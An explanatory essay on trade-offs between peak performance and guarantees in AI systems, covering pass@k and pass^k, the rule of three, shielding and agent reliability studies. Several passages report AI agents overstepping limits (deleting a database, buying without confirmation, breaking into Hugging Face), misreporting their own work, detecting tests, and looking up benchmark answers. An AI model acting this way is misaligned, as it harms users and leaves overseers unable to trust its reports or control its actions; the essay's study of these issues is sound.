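# Peak performance and guaranteed outcomes in AI systems: does one cost the other?

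## What do "peak performance" and "guaranteed outcome" mean?

Most artificial intelligence (AI) in use today consists of learned systems, such as image classifiers, chatbots and agents that carry out tasks on a computer, whose behaviour comes from training on data or rewards rather than from hand-written rules. Their makers compete on performance, the score a system reaches on a set of tasks. Engineers who build aircraft or medical devices must also show, before anyone relies on the product, that certain failures will not happen or will happen very rarely. People disagree about whether learned systems can meet that standard without losing what makes them useful, partly because the words are ambiguous. "Performance" may refer to a system's best, typical or worst attempt, and "guarantee" may refer to anything from a mathematical proof to a long run of tests without a failure.

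### Learned systems and written programs

A programmer who writes payroll software starts from a specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. It might require, for instance, that the tax withheld equal the rate times the taxable pay, rounded to the cent. Each line of code implements some part of the specification, and a reviewer can compare the two. To train an AI system, a developer instead collects examples or defines a reward, and an algorithm adjusts a very large number of numerical parameters until the outputs score well. No parameter corresponds to a particular part of a specification, and often nobody has written a specification.

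Developers accept this because for many tasks nobody can write the rules. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a physicist who could program a rocket's steering but not the image processing she uses to recognise her own mother. The drawback is a loss of assurance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that engineers can use control theory to validate that an aircraft has an extremely low chance of failure, and that modern machine learning has no equivalent. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop that Rajeev Alur organised, describes much the same gap for today's large models.

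Learned systems can also respond differently to the same input. A language model produces text piece by piece and usually chooses each piece partly at random, so the behavior of an agent built on one is partly random too. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that traditional software is normally deterministic. A payroll program therefore either handles a case or does not, while a language model has some probability of handling it. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) show three programming problems that their model Codex solved in a single attempt with probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

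### Peak, average and worst case

Average performance is the expected score of a single attempt over a set of tasks. Peak performance is the best result a system can reach, such as its best answer out of many attempts. Worst-case performance is the lowest score over all inputs or conditions in a stated set.

For systems that behave randomly, researchers often measure the peak with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. On the problem that Codex solved once in 200 attempts, it would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts. Over the whole set of 164 problems, Codex solved 28.8% with one attempt each and 70.2% with a hundred. These figures come from an early model, but reaching the peak still depends on being able to pick out a successful attempt. Chen and colleagues describe pass@k as the score of the best sample when an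 oracle that knows the tests chooses it. A further-trained version of Codex solved 37.7% of the problems with one attempt, and 77.5% with a hundred attempts when unit tests (short programs that check a function's output) were used to select among them. When the researchers instead chose the sample to which the model assigned the highest average probability, without using the tests, the figure was 44.5%, so a user who couldn't recognise the right answer would have seen only a small part of the gain.

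Some users have no interest in the best of many attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, tested agents in simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, where a company must handle the same kind of request correctly every time and cannot pick the best of five refunds. They proposed pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. With k = 1, pass^k and pass@k are both simply average performance. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

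pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k = p^k.

Suppose system A succeeds with probability 0.6 on every task, while system B always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the other half.

| Measure | System A | System B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99 | 0.50 | A |
| pass^5 | 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08 | 0.50 | B |

B gets the same result on a given task every time, so repeated attempts change only A's results. A's lead grows when one success is enough and disappears when every attempt must succeed. Two attempts are enough to erase it, because A succeeds on both only 36% of the time (0.6²). Someone who can check each output and try again is therefore better off with A, which solves 99% of tasks with up to five attempts and a perfect check, using about 1.65 attempts per task on average. Someone who has no check and will send the same request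 repeatedly has good reason to prefer B.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, insist on computing measures such as pass@5 and pass^5 for each task first and then averaging. Putting B's overall success rate of 0.5 straight into the formulas gives a pass@5 of 0.97 and a pass^5 of 0.03, when both are really 0.50.

Worst-case performance depends on which tasks are included. Across all tasks, A's lowest success probability is 0.6 and B's is zero. Across the half that B can do, B's lowest is 1, so B could carry a very strong guarantee on those tasks if someone could identify them in advance. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an organisation can give the tasks an agent fails on to people if those tasks are a fixed and identifiable subset, but not if the failures are unpredictable. An average score does not distinguish the two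 situations. Yet according to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many publications report only pass@1, too often from a single run.

Real systems fall between A and B. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop's tasks on one attempt and about 25% on all eight attempts. If it had a 61% chance of completing every task, it would have succeeded on all eight attempts for only about 2% of them, so it must have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

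### Four kinds of guarantee

A guarantee is a justified claim that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set, or fails with at most a stated probability. Reliability is a measure of how consistently and predictably a system has succeeded. A guarantee covers only what its specification includes, and specifications leave out some requirements. For example, the automatic scoring in τ-bench compares a shop's database at the end of a conversation with the correct final state. An agent that makes the right refund without first asking the customer to confirm it may therefore pass, even though it has broken the shop's policy.

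Proofs give the strongest guarantees because they cover every case at once. For example, we can prove that in any group of thirteen people, at least two have birthdays in the same month, without surveying any groups. For learned systems, verification software can sometimes prove that no change below a certain size to an image will alter a classifier's label. *Science of Safe AI* also cites ACAS Xu, a family of neural networks for preventing mid-air collisions between unmanned aircraft and other aircraft, as a standard test case for proofs about how outputs relate to inputs. Such proofs quickly become harder as networks grow, and many properties that people care about, such as whether a picture shows a pedestrian, have no formula from which a proof could start. For systems that act in the world, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes combining a specification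 of acceptable effects, a mathematical model of the world and a verifier that checks one against the other. A proof that an agent never injures anyone would then need formal definitions of harm and causation, and it would hold only as far as the model of the world was right.

A bound on the error probability allows failures but limits how often they occur. For example, if a traveller sets two alarm clocks that each fail on at most one morning in 100, and the failures are independent, both clocks fail on at most one morning in 10,000. Dalrymple and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a car that detects obstacles with separate kinds of sensor. This calculation depends on the failures being independent, but two clocks on one socket stop together in a power cut, and fog may prevent more than one sensor from detecting obstacles. Bounds of this kind often rely on assumptions about the inputs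 too, and they can fail when the inputs no longer match those assumptions.

Developers can also leave the system unchanged and enforce a rule while it runs. Many lorries carry a speed limiter that cuts the fuel at around 90 km/h. The limiter works the same way for careful and reckless drivers, so the haulier does not need to predict how the driver will behave. But it controls only the engine, so a loaded lorry can still go faster downhill. A monitor around a learned system similarly blocks or replaces outputs that break a rule, but it has to be able to check the rule at that moment. Speed is easy to measure, while the truth of a chatbot's statement about history is usually hard to check. *Science of Safe AI* names this lack of ground truth during operation as the main limit on monitoring.

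The last of these is the statistical claim from testing. Surgeons sometimes report a series of operations without a death or serious complication, but such a series does not show that the risk is zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded them of a simple formula, now known as the rule of three. Observing no failures in n independent trials supports a failure rate below about 3/n, at 95% confidence. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. Three hundred operations without a complication therefore support a complication rate below 1%. The 95% means that if the rate were higher than that, a series this long would be free of complications less than one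 time in twenty.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests of AI models. A test of 520 prompts with no harmful output supports a harmful-output rate below 0.57%. Lowering that bound to one in a thousand takes about 3,000 prompts with no harmful output, and lowering it to one in ten thousand takes about 30,000, so testing alone takes a great deal of work when failures are rare.

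The rule assumes independent trials, but test prompts are rarely independent because people write many variants of a few templates. In one of Kaur's illustrations, each template has 25 variants, and their outcomes have a modest correlation of 0.1. Each prompt then provides less than a third as much information as an independent one, so the 520 prompts count as roughly 153 independent prompts, and the bound rises to 2%.

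It also assumes that the trials resemble later use. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an autonomous car that has driven a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One might conclude that it fails less than once in a million miles, though the rule of three gives a limit of three failures per million miles, with 95% confidence. Neither figure is reliable if conditions change, for instance if other motorists start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. The system must also stay the same, so the result doesn't carry over to a model that its developer has retrained since the test. The rule also can't be relied on for a model that can detect a test and behave differently during it, because its behavior in the trials may not match its behavior in use.

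### The argument for a trade-off

The argument that guarantees take away what is valuable in learned systems rests on three premises:

1. The value of a learned system lies in its peak performance.
2. A guarantee forbids some behaviour that the system could otherwise produce.
3. Forbidding behaviour lowers performance.

If all these premises are true, every guarantee removes some of the system's value. Each premise is plausible but can be false. Whether the value lies in peak performance depends on how the system is used, as the buyers of A and B show.

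The premise that guarantees forbid behaviour is clearly true of the speed limiter. It fits testing less well, because three hundred clean trials describe a system without changing it. Testing does forbid behaviour when release depends on the result, because the developer must then change or withhold whatever fails.

Forbidding some behaviour never improves the best available option, but it leaves peak performance unchanged if the best option is still allowed. A limiter set at 90 km/h makes no difference on a route where the best trip never goes above 90. Any observed loss therefore has to be separated into an inherent part, which follows from the task and the guarantee, and a part due to the method, which better training or proof techniques could remove. Specialists differ in their expectations. The *Singapore Consensus* calls the conversion of learned skills into verified code "a form of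 capability reduction", so long as the system can convert only part of what it knows. Dalrymple and colleagues think that systems with guarantees could plausibly remain competitive with systems that have none.

A guarantee can also cause losses that a performance score does not measure. It may lower quality, meaning that the answers get worse. It may narrow scope, the range of inputs and tasks that the system accepts, or reduce coverage, the share of questions that it answers instead of declining. It may add computing time, as when system A makes repeated attempts and a checker examines each one. It may also require effort of proof, which is the work of writing the specification, running the verifier or collecting 30,000 clean trials. Developers can often trade one of these losses for another. For example, if system B's owner identifies the tasks on which it fails and has it decline them,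 every answer it gives is correct, but it answers half as many questions.

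## Is peak performance the goal of AI systems?

The argument for a trade-off starts from the premise that a learned system's value lies in its peak performance. Developers show what they value by what they optimize in training, which scores they publish and which models they withhold from release, and users do so by which errors they tolerate.

### Training and testing aim at an average

Ordinary training optimizes averages and gives no extra reward for the best attempt out of many. For an image classifier, the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to lower the average penalty for wrong answers on the training images. For a language model, training first raises the average log probability that the model assigns to the piece of text that actually comes next. In the reinforcement learning that usually follows, the model attempts tasks, and the algorithm raises the expected reward of a single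 attempt. Some researchers have begun to train directly for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

Suppose training could produce either system B, which always solves the same half of its tasks, or an erratic model, which solves each task with probability 0.3 on any attempt. The expected reward is 0.5 for B and 0.3 for the erratic model, so ordinary training favours B. With ten attempts per task, however, the erratic model would solve about 97% of the tasks at least once, while B would still solve half. A developer who cared only about peak performance would therefore want the erratic model.

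Optimising average performance does not necessarily prevent rare disasters either. For example, a cautious assistant might earn a reward of 0.90 on every task, while a bold one earns 0.95 on 999 tasks in 1,000 and deletes a customer's files on the other. If the developer scores the deletion at −10, the bold assistant has the higher average, 0.94 against 0.90. If the developer scores it at −100, the bold assistant's average drops to 0.85 and training favours the cautious one. An average can therefore reflect rare disasters if they occur during training and the developer scores them realistically. A failure that happens once in ten million tasks will probably meet neither condition.

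Rabanser and colleagues describe mean task success as the dominant measure for AI agents, and they object that it counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as equal failures. Many benchmarks also give no credit for declining to answer, so a model that guesses can score higher than one that declines.

### When one success is enough

People may use a system in ways that its training did not aim at, so the aim of training doesn't determine what makes the system valuable. For a mathematician who has a program that checks formal proofs, peak performance is the goal, because she can use a model that finds a proof once in a thousand attempts. If each attempt and its check cost ten cents, she pays about $100 for a theorem, and the failures do her no other harm.

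Peak performance is less clearly the goal for a chemist looking for a drug, even though he needs only one success. Suppose one proposed molecule in a thousand works, and a laboratory screen wrongly passes 1% of those that don't. About ten useless molecules will pass for every useful one, and the later tests that tell them apart take years and a lot of money. A model that proposes fewer bad candidates may be more useful to him than one whose best candidate is slightly better.

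A company that lets an agent handle refunds needs consistently correct decisions more than high peak performance. If the agent decides 200 requests a day and gets each one right with probability 0.99, it will make two wrong decisions a day on average. If its errors are independent, only about 13% of days will pass without one. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts out of five and denies the identical request on the other two. Customers who compare their results will find that the airline has treated them differently for no reason, and some may sue.

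The Princeton researchers distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, from automation, where the output is the final action. They think this explains why coding assistants spread so widely despite their mistakes. An agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks but fails unpredictably on the rest can help a programmer who reads its work, but nobody should leave it to run a database alone. They also say that creative work doesn't require the same consistency, because a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would be useless.

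Reviewing a model's output takes time, though. In a study of more than 80,000 people by the AI company Anthropic, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, the most common worry about AI was unreliability, a category that included the burden of checking the output. If checking an answer takes as long as writing it, the reviewer gains nothing from even the model's best work.

How capable a model appears also depends on how often its user needs it to succeed. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in the working time of a skilled person, that the model completes with a given probability. It publishes one horizon for 50% success and another for 80%. Suppose that an agent runs a constant risk of going wrong in each minute of work, and that its 50% horizon is h. Its chance of finishing a task of length t is then 0.5^(t/h), which gives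 the following horizons for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour:

| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds |

Real agents need not follow this curve exactly. In METR's first paper on the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, which is somewhat shorter than a constant risk would imply. Horizons have since grown much longer, but a user who needs 99% success should still expect to hand over tasks much shorter than the 50% horizon.

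### Did the industry lower its standard?

In *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that much successful machine learning never needed perfect accuracy. A bad film recommendation wastes a few seconds, and a service that recommends well on average makes money. But people who buy a software product expect it to work every time, and Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI companies had underestimated how much work this would take.

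Carchidi is more critical in *Performance (Not) Guaranteed*. He thinks the industry has been lowering its standard for releasing AI models since deep learning took off in 2012, and more quickly since 2022. He defines a performance guarantee as reliability good enough to deploy a product for its advertised purpose without regular human oversight. This is a weaker requirement than a proof or a bound on the error probability, but in his view chatbots and self-driving cars both fell short of it. He quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who wrote in 2018 that deep learning brought short-term gain but long-term debt, because it is fairly easy to build systems that work in some limited set of circumstances but quite difficult to guarantee that they will work on new data unlike their training data.

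Carchidi's main example comes from Blocksworld, a set of puzzles about stacking blocks in a required order. Researchers at Arizona State University found that o1-preview, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024, did far better on these puzzles than earlier language models, but its score fell sharply as the puzzles got larger. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all of them in a fraction of the time. Carchidi rejects the defense that o1-preview is a general system while Fast Downward only plans, arguing that a system whose plans fail as problems grow hardly deserves credit for planning.

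The comparison shows that a general model can score well without having a dependable method, but it supports the claim about standards less well. Fast Downward has a perfect score but a very narrow scope, since someone must describe each puzzle in a formal language and it cannot read an email or write a letter. o1-preview is also two years old. The historical claim assumes that companies once held learned systems to a high standard, but they were shipping spam filters and speech recognition with obvious error rates long before ChatGPT.

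Perhaps the uses of AI systems have changed more than the standard for judging them. Learned systems used to work mostly where errors did little harm, such as in ranking search results. Companies have since given them jobs that people used to do, or that ordinary software did dependably. Some of the resulting failures are well known. Rabanser and colleagues list a Replit coding assistant that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's web-browsing agent, Operator, which bought something without the user's confirmation. Both agents had looked capable in their developers' assessments.

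### Whether reliability comes with accuracy

If reliability improved along with accuracy, the choice between peak and dependable performance would matter less, because developers who pursued the peak would get dependability too. Rabanser and colleagues tested whether the two improve together in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026, using the benchmarks GAIA and τ-bench. The version of GAIA they ran has 165 tasks for a general assistant, which must browse the web, handle files and reason over several steps. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service simulation, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

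Every agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers then reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the names and formats of the data that the tools returned. They also asked each agent how confident it was in its own result. From all this they computed twelve metrics in four groups:

- Consistency is high when repeated runs end the same way, take similar steps and cost similar amounts.
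- Robustness is the share of an agent's accuracy that survives rewording, tool failures and changed formats.
- Predictability is high when an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- Safety combines how often an agent breaks a rule, for example by charging the wrong amount, with how serious the breach is.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide the catastrophic harm an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

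Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily while the reliability score rose only a little. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the website that accompanies the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

| Measure | Least reliable agent | Most reliable agent |
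|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.87 |
| Same outcome on repeated runs | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Confidence matches success rate | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| Confidence separates successes from failures | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| Accuracy kept after rewording | 0.83 | 0.84 |

Accuracy and reliability have different scales, so the finding that reliability rises more slowly needs careful interpretation. Even the weakest agent scores 0.69 on reliability, which leaves little room to improve. The better agent closes about 70% of the gap to a perfect score in accuracy and 58% in reliability, a much smaller difference than the raw scores suggest. The uneven progress within reliability is more striking. Agents have become much better at stating realistic confidence levels, but these two agents hardly differ in how often they repeat an outcome or how well they handle a reworded request.

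#### How the researchers score consistency

The study's preprint contained a mistake in the score for repeating an outcome. Let p̂ be the share of successes in K runs of one task. The preprint's formula divided an estimate of the variance of the runs by p̂(1 − p̂) and subtracted the result from 1. It used the standard estimate of a population's variance from a sample, which for yes/no results equals K/(K − 1) × p̂(1 − p̂). The division therefore gave K/(K − 1) for every task with mixed results, whatever the mixture. With five runs that is 1.25, so the score came to −0.25, which the formula replaced with zero. An agent that succeeded four times out of five got the same zero as an agent that succeeded three times, and the average score over all tasks was the share of tasks on which all five runs agreed.

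Four readers noticed the mistake, and the final version of the paper uses the observed variance divided by 0.25, the largest variance that yes/no results can have. The score for a task then becomes

1 − p̂(1 − p̂)/0.25 = (2p̂ − 1)².

Under the corrected formula, five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36 and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. System A, with its 60% chance on every task, would average about 0.23 under this formula and about 0.09 under the preprint's. System B, whose runs always agree, scores 1 under both. The corrected score is somewhat too high when there are few runs. An agent that tossed a coin on every task would average 0.2 over five runs, because five results cannot split evenly and some sets of five are lopsided by chance.

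An agent also scores 1 if it fails every task every time. Smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, which is one of the study's more surprising results. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways of solving a task. Part of the reason may simply be that a weak model fails many tasks on all five runs, which the formula counts as consistency. The tracker's table fits this explanation. The agent with 16.7% accuracy scores 0.80 for repeating outcomes, while the lowest score, 0.55, belongs to an agent that gets about half its tasks right and so has the most room to vary.

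The researchers consider the objection that sufficiently capable models will be reliable anyway. They accept this for a model that is always right, but reply that current models are far from that point and that developers keep writing harder benchmarks. In the same table, however, the four agents with accuracy above 74% all score between 0.81 and 0.87 for repeating outcomes, and no other agent exceeds 0.80. High accuracy seems to bring this kind of consistency eventually. It has not brought a similar improvement in agents' ability to tell their successes from their failures. On GAIA, that ability has stagnated, and in some recent models it has become worse.

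Two features of the tests affect how well the results apply to everyday use. The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of text where the model allowed it, so people who use normal settings may see more variation. They also found that agents could find GAIA's answers, in some cases by going straight to a website that hosted a copy. They blocked the ways they knew of for the final version, but a high score on a public benchmark may partly measure how well an agent searches for the answers.

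### Driving as a test of rare failures

Driving is the clearest example of a task where peak performance hardly matters. *Humans are very reliable agents*, a 2022 forum essay, gives this as the main reason self-driving cars had disappointed while language and image models improved rapidly. Benchmarks judge models by average performance, but a car has to match the worst-case performance of human drivers.

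The essay supports the point with a rough calculation. The United States has about one traffic death per 100 million miles. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in ten billion. A good classifier of handwritten digits gets about one image in a thousand wrong, and the most reliable text generator in the essay, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, failed about three times in 100,000. By this estimate, human drivers were around five orders of magnitude more reliable than the text generator. Each further "nine" of reliability (from 99.9% to 99.99%, for example) typically takes another round of engineering.

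Readers of the essay reasonably objected that most driving decisions are not matters of life and death, because the driver can correct a bad one a moment later. They also pointed out that road builders and car makers have spent a century making sure ordinary human mistakes rarely kill anyone. One commenter added that people avoid disasters largely by acting cautiously when they are unsure, such as by slowing down when they see something strange ahead. The figure of one in ten billion therefore describes drivers, cars and roads together, and is a poor measure of how often a person errs. A learned system can likewise have very few disasters without being nearly perfect at each step, if it notices its mistakes in time and has room to recover.

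Another route is to let the system do less. The essay, whose author worked on AI for McDonald's drive-throughs, estimates that a language model could have at most one racist outburst per about 2.5 billion customers to match the human staff. The company did not let the model generate any text. People wrote and approved every line the system could speak, which made its scope very narrow but ensured that it could not insult customers.

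Driverless taxis now run as a regular service in several American cities, inside areas that their operators choose. In a peer-reviewed study (2025), Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at the operator Waymo analyzed crashes over 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than they would expect from human drivers over the same distance in the same places. Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but such a large difference would be hard to explain by that alone.

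A distance of 56.7 million miles is still too short to prove much about deaths. By the rule of three, even with no deaths, it would only support a rate below about 5.3 per 100 million miles, roughly five times the human rate. To show with 95% confidence that they kill fewer people than human drivers do, driverless cars would have to travel about 300 million miles without a death, with much the same software throughout. Injuries are more common, so evidence about them accumulates faster, and operators and regulators have to rely on it in the meantime.

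### A capable model that OpenAI withheld

Car makers have long had to answer to regulators and courts, while developers of general-purpose models have had more freedom to release whatever performs best. Even so, in September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, which carries the Wall Street Journal's report, the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help.

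Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead without asking permission. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, adds that it sometimes tried to use outside tools or services when doing so could be unsafe. Neither problem is a lack of ability, and a user who looked only at finished tasks might well have preferred the new model.

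OpenAI had reason to be sensitive about models acting without permission. Earlier in the summer, hundreds of its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face while working on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then built an evaluation to test whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond what its user has authorised. On the launch page for *GPT-6 Astra*, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That result cannot show that the risk is zero, but OpenAI had advertised the improvement, and GPT-6.1 Astra would have reversed some of it.

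The decision suggests that OpenAI treats acceptable conduct as a threshold and pursues capability among the models that pass it. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness", the company's term for giving up too easily when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less lazy and more inclined to overstep. This could happen because more persistence necessarily means less restraint, or because the training rewarded finished tasks with too little regard for how the model finished them.

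Later events give some support to the second reading. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed after cutting off the models' internet access. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* promises better results on demanding tasks with less generated text. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, adds that the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model follows human intent. If so, OpenAI regained most of the lost ground in about seven weeks without giving up capability.

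However, the recovery was incomplete. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on their own work, which resembles the dishonesty that had counted against GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, so its good scores are weaker evidence of how it will behave for customers.

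## Must a guarantee lower the best achievable performance?

The case of GPT-6.1 Astra left it unclear whether persistence and restraint conflict. The same question arises whenever a system scores worse after its developers add a guarantee. A short mathematical argument shows when forbidding some behaviour must lower performance.

### The best behaviour with and without a guarantee

Suppose we could list every way a system might behave and give each behaviour a score. Let J∗ be the highest score on the list, and let J∗_G be the highest score among the behaviours that meet a guarantee G. Every behaviour on the shorter list is also on the full one, so

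J∗_G ≤ J∗.

A guarantee therefore never raises the best achievable score. The score stays at J∗ if at least one of the best behaviours meets the guarantee, because that behaviour is still on the shorter list. Otherwise, everything on the shorter list scores less than J∗.

For example, suppose a courier can reach a customer in 30 minutes over a bridge, 30 minutes by the ring road or 45 minutes through the town centre. If he promises never to use the bridge, his best time is still 30 minutes, but if he promises to avoid the ring road as well, it rises to 45. He cannot keep a promise to arrive within 20 minutes, because no route is that fast. When no behaviour meets a guarantee, as can easily happen with a system of very broad scope, the developer has to weaken the guarantee or narrow the scope.

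If the score is an average over many tasks, the loss also depends on how often the best behaviour would break the guarantee. Suppose each task scores between 0 and 1, and this happens on one task in 1,000. A system that refused those tasks and changed nothing else would lose at most 0.001 from its average. A real system may recognise them poorly and refuse fifty harmless tasks for every dangerous one. That could lower its average by about 0.05, nearly all of it from tasks refused by mistake.

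### What training actually reaches

Training rarely finds the best possible behaviour, so a constraint can raise the score a system actually reaches. For example, a chess teacher might tell beginners never to give up their queen for a weaker piece. The rule lowers the best possible play because it forbids some brilliant sacrifices, but most beginners will win more games if they follow it.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, found a similar effect in agents that learn by trial and error. They put a program called a shield between the agent and its environment. Before training, an algorithm uses a safety rule and a simplified model of the environment to compute which actions could lead to a violation, and the shield blocks those actions. The algorithm has to account for later steps, because a car heading for a cliff must brake long before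 the edge. The shielded agents scored at least as well as the unshielded ones, and in most cases learned better. Blocking unsafe actions leaves more of the training for actions that might be useful.

However, the agent may come to depend on the shield. In an experiment in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), every shielded agent earned more reward during training than the unshielded one. When the researchers removed the shield after training, the unshielded agent clearly did better than the shielded agents and broke the safety rule less often. Agents whose shield had given them no feedback about unsafe actions had never learned to avoid those actions.

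A shield can also lower the score. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) describes a task called Refuel, in which an agent must reach a goal without running out of fuel and cannot fully predict how far each move will take it. The shield makes the agent turn back to a recharging station whenever going on might leave it stranded. With a limit of about 13 steps, the unshielded agent often reached the goal by taking that risk, while the shielded agent never reached it. With more steps the difference faded, because the shielded agent had time to recharge and try again.

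### Inherent cost and method cost

Let T be the score of a system that developers trained without the guarantee, and T_G the score of one that they trained to meet it. The guaranteed system falls short of the best overall behaviour by

J∗ − T_G = (J∗ − J∗_G) + (J∗_G − T_G).

Here J∗ − J∗_G is the inherent cost, which no training method can remove, and J∗_G − T_G is the method cost. An experiment usually compares the guaranteed system with an ordinary one, and ordinary training has a shortfall of its own, J∗ − T. The loss that researchers observe is therefore

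T − T_G = inherent cost + method cost − shortfall of ordinary training.

Some invented scores show how these quantities can differ:

| Behaviour | Score |
|---|---|
| Best overall (J∗) | 0.95 |
| Best that meets the guarantee (J∗_G) | 0.93 |
| Trained without the guarantee (T) | 0.85 |
| Trained to meet the guarantee (T_G) | 0.80 |

The guarantee lowers the best achievable score by 0.02, which is the inherent loss. The guaranteed system falls 0.13 short of that lower best because of its method, while the ordinary system falls 0.10 short of its own best. The observed loss is therefore 0.02 + 0.13 − 0.10 = 0.05. If a better method raised the guaranteed system's score from 0.80 to 0.90, it would beat the ordinary system by 0.05, but the inherent loss would still be 0.02. The observed loss can thus be larger or smaller than the inherent loss, and a gain doesn't show that the inherent loss is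 zero.

Researchers can measure T and T_G but seldom know J∗ or J∗_G. They can still put an upper bound on the inherent cost by building a system that meets the guarantee. If scores cannot exceed 1 and such a system scores 0.90, the inherent cost is at most 0.10. Failed attempts to build a better system don't establish a lower bound, because someone may later find a better method. Showing that a guarantee must lower the best achievable performance requires a proof. Theorists have proved this for a few simplified problems, including an artificial version of image classification.

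Proof methods often lower performance more than the guarantee itself requires, because they certify only part of the acceptable behaviour. A simple verifier might track the range of each quantity but not how the quantities depend on each other. Given an x between 0 and 1, it calculates that x − x lies between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. A developer who relies on this verifier must reject a safe system that it cannot certify, or train a different one that is easier to verify.

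Shields have the same weakness, since their model must allow for everything the real environment might do. If a car can stop within 40 metres but the model allows for 60, the shield will brake 20 metres too early. Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shield to interfere as little as possible, but it can allow only actions that are safe under its model of the environment. A more accurate model would let the car drive closer to the cliff with the same guarantee.

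### Skis and an unreliable forecast

In some small problems, researchers can compute exactly how much a guarantee must lower the best achievable performance. Suppose a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10, and does not know how many days she will ski. Companies face the same choice when they rent or buy computer servers. *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions* (Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina, 2024, a corrected version of their 2018 paper) gives the skier a machine-learned forecast and makes no assumption about its accuracy.

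If the skier knew how long the season would last, she would spend least by renting throughout a season of fewer than 10 days and buying on the first day of a longer one. Suppose the forecast is 30 days. If she trusts it completely, she buys on day 1 and pays 10. That is the minimum if the forecast is right, but ten times the minimum if the season ends that evening. If she instead buys at the start of day 5, she pays 4 in rent and 10 for the skis, a total of 14. The minimum is 10 if the forecast is right and 5 if the season ends that day.

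| Day of purchase | Total cost | Cost ÷ minimum, forecast right | Cost ÷ minimum, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 12 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| 5 | 14 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 19 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

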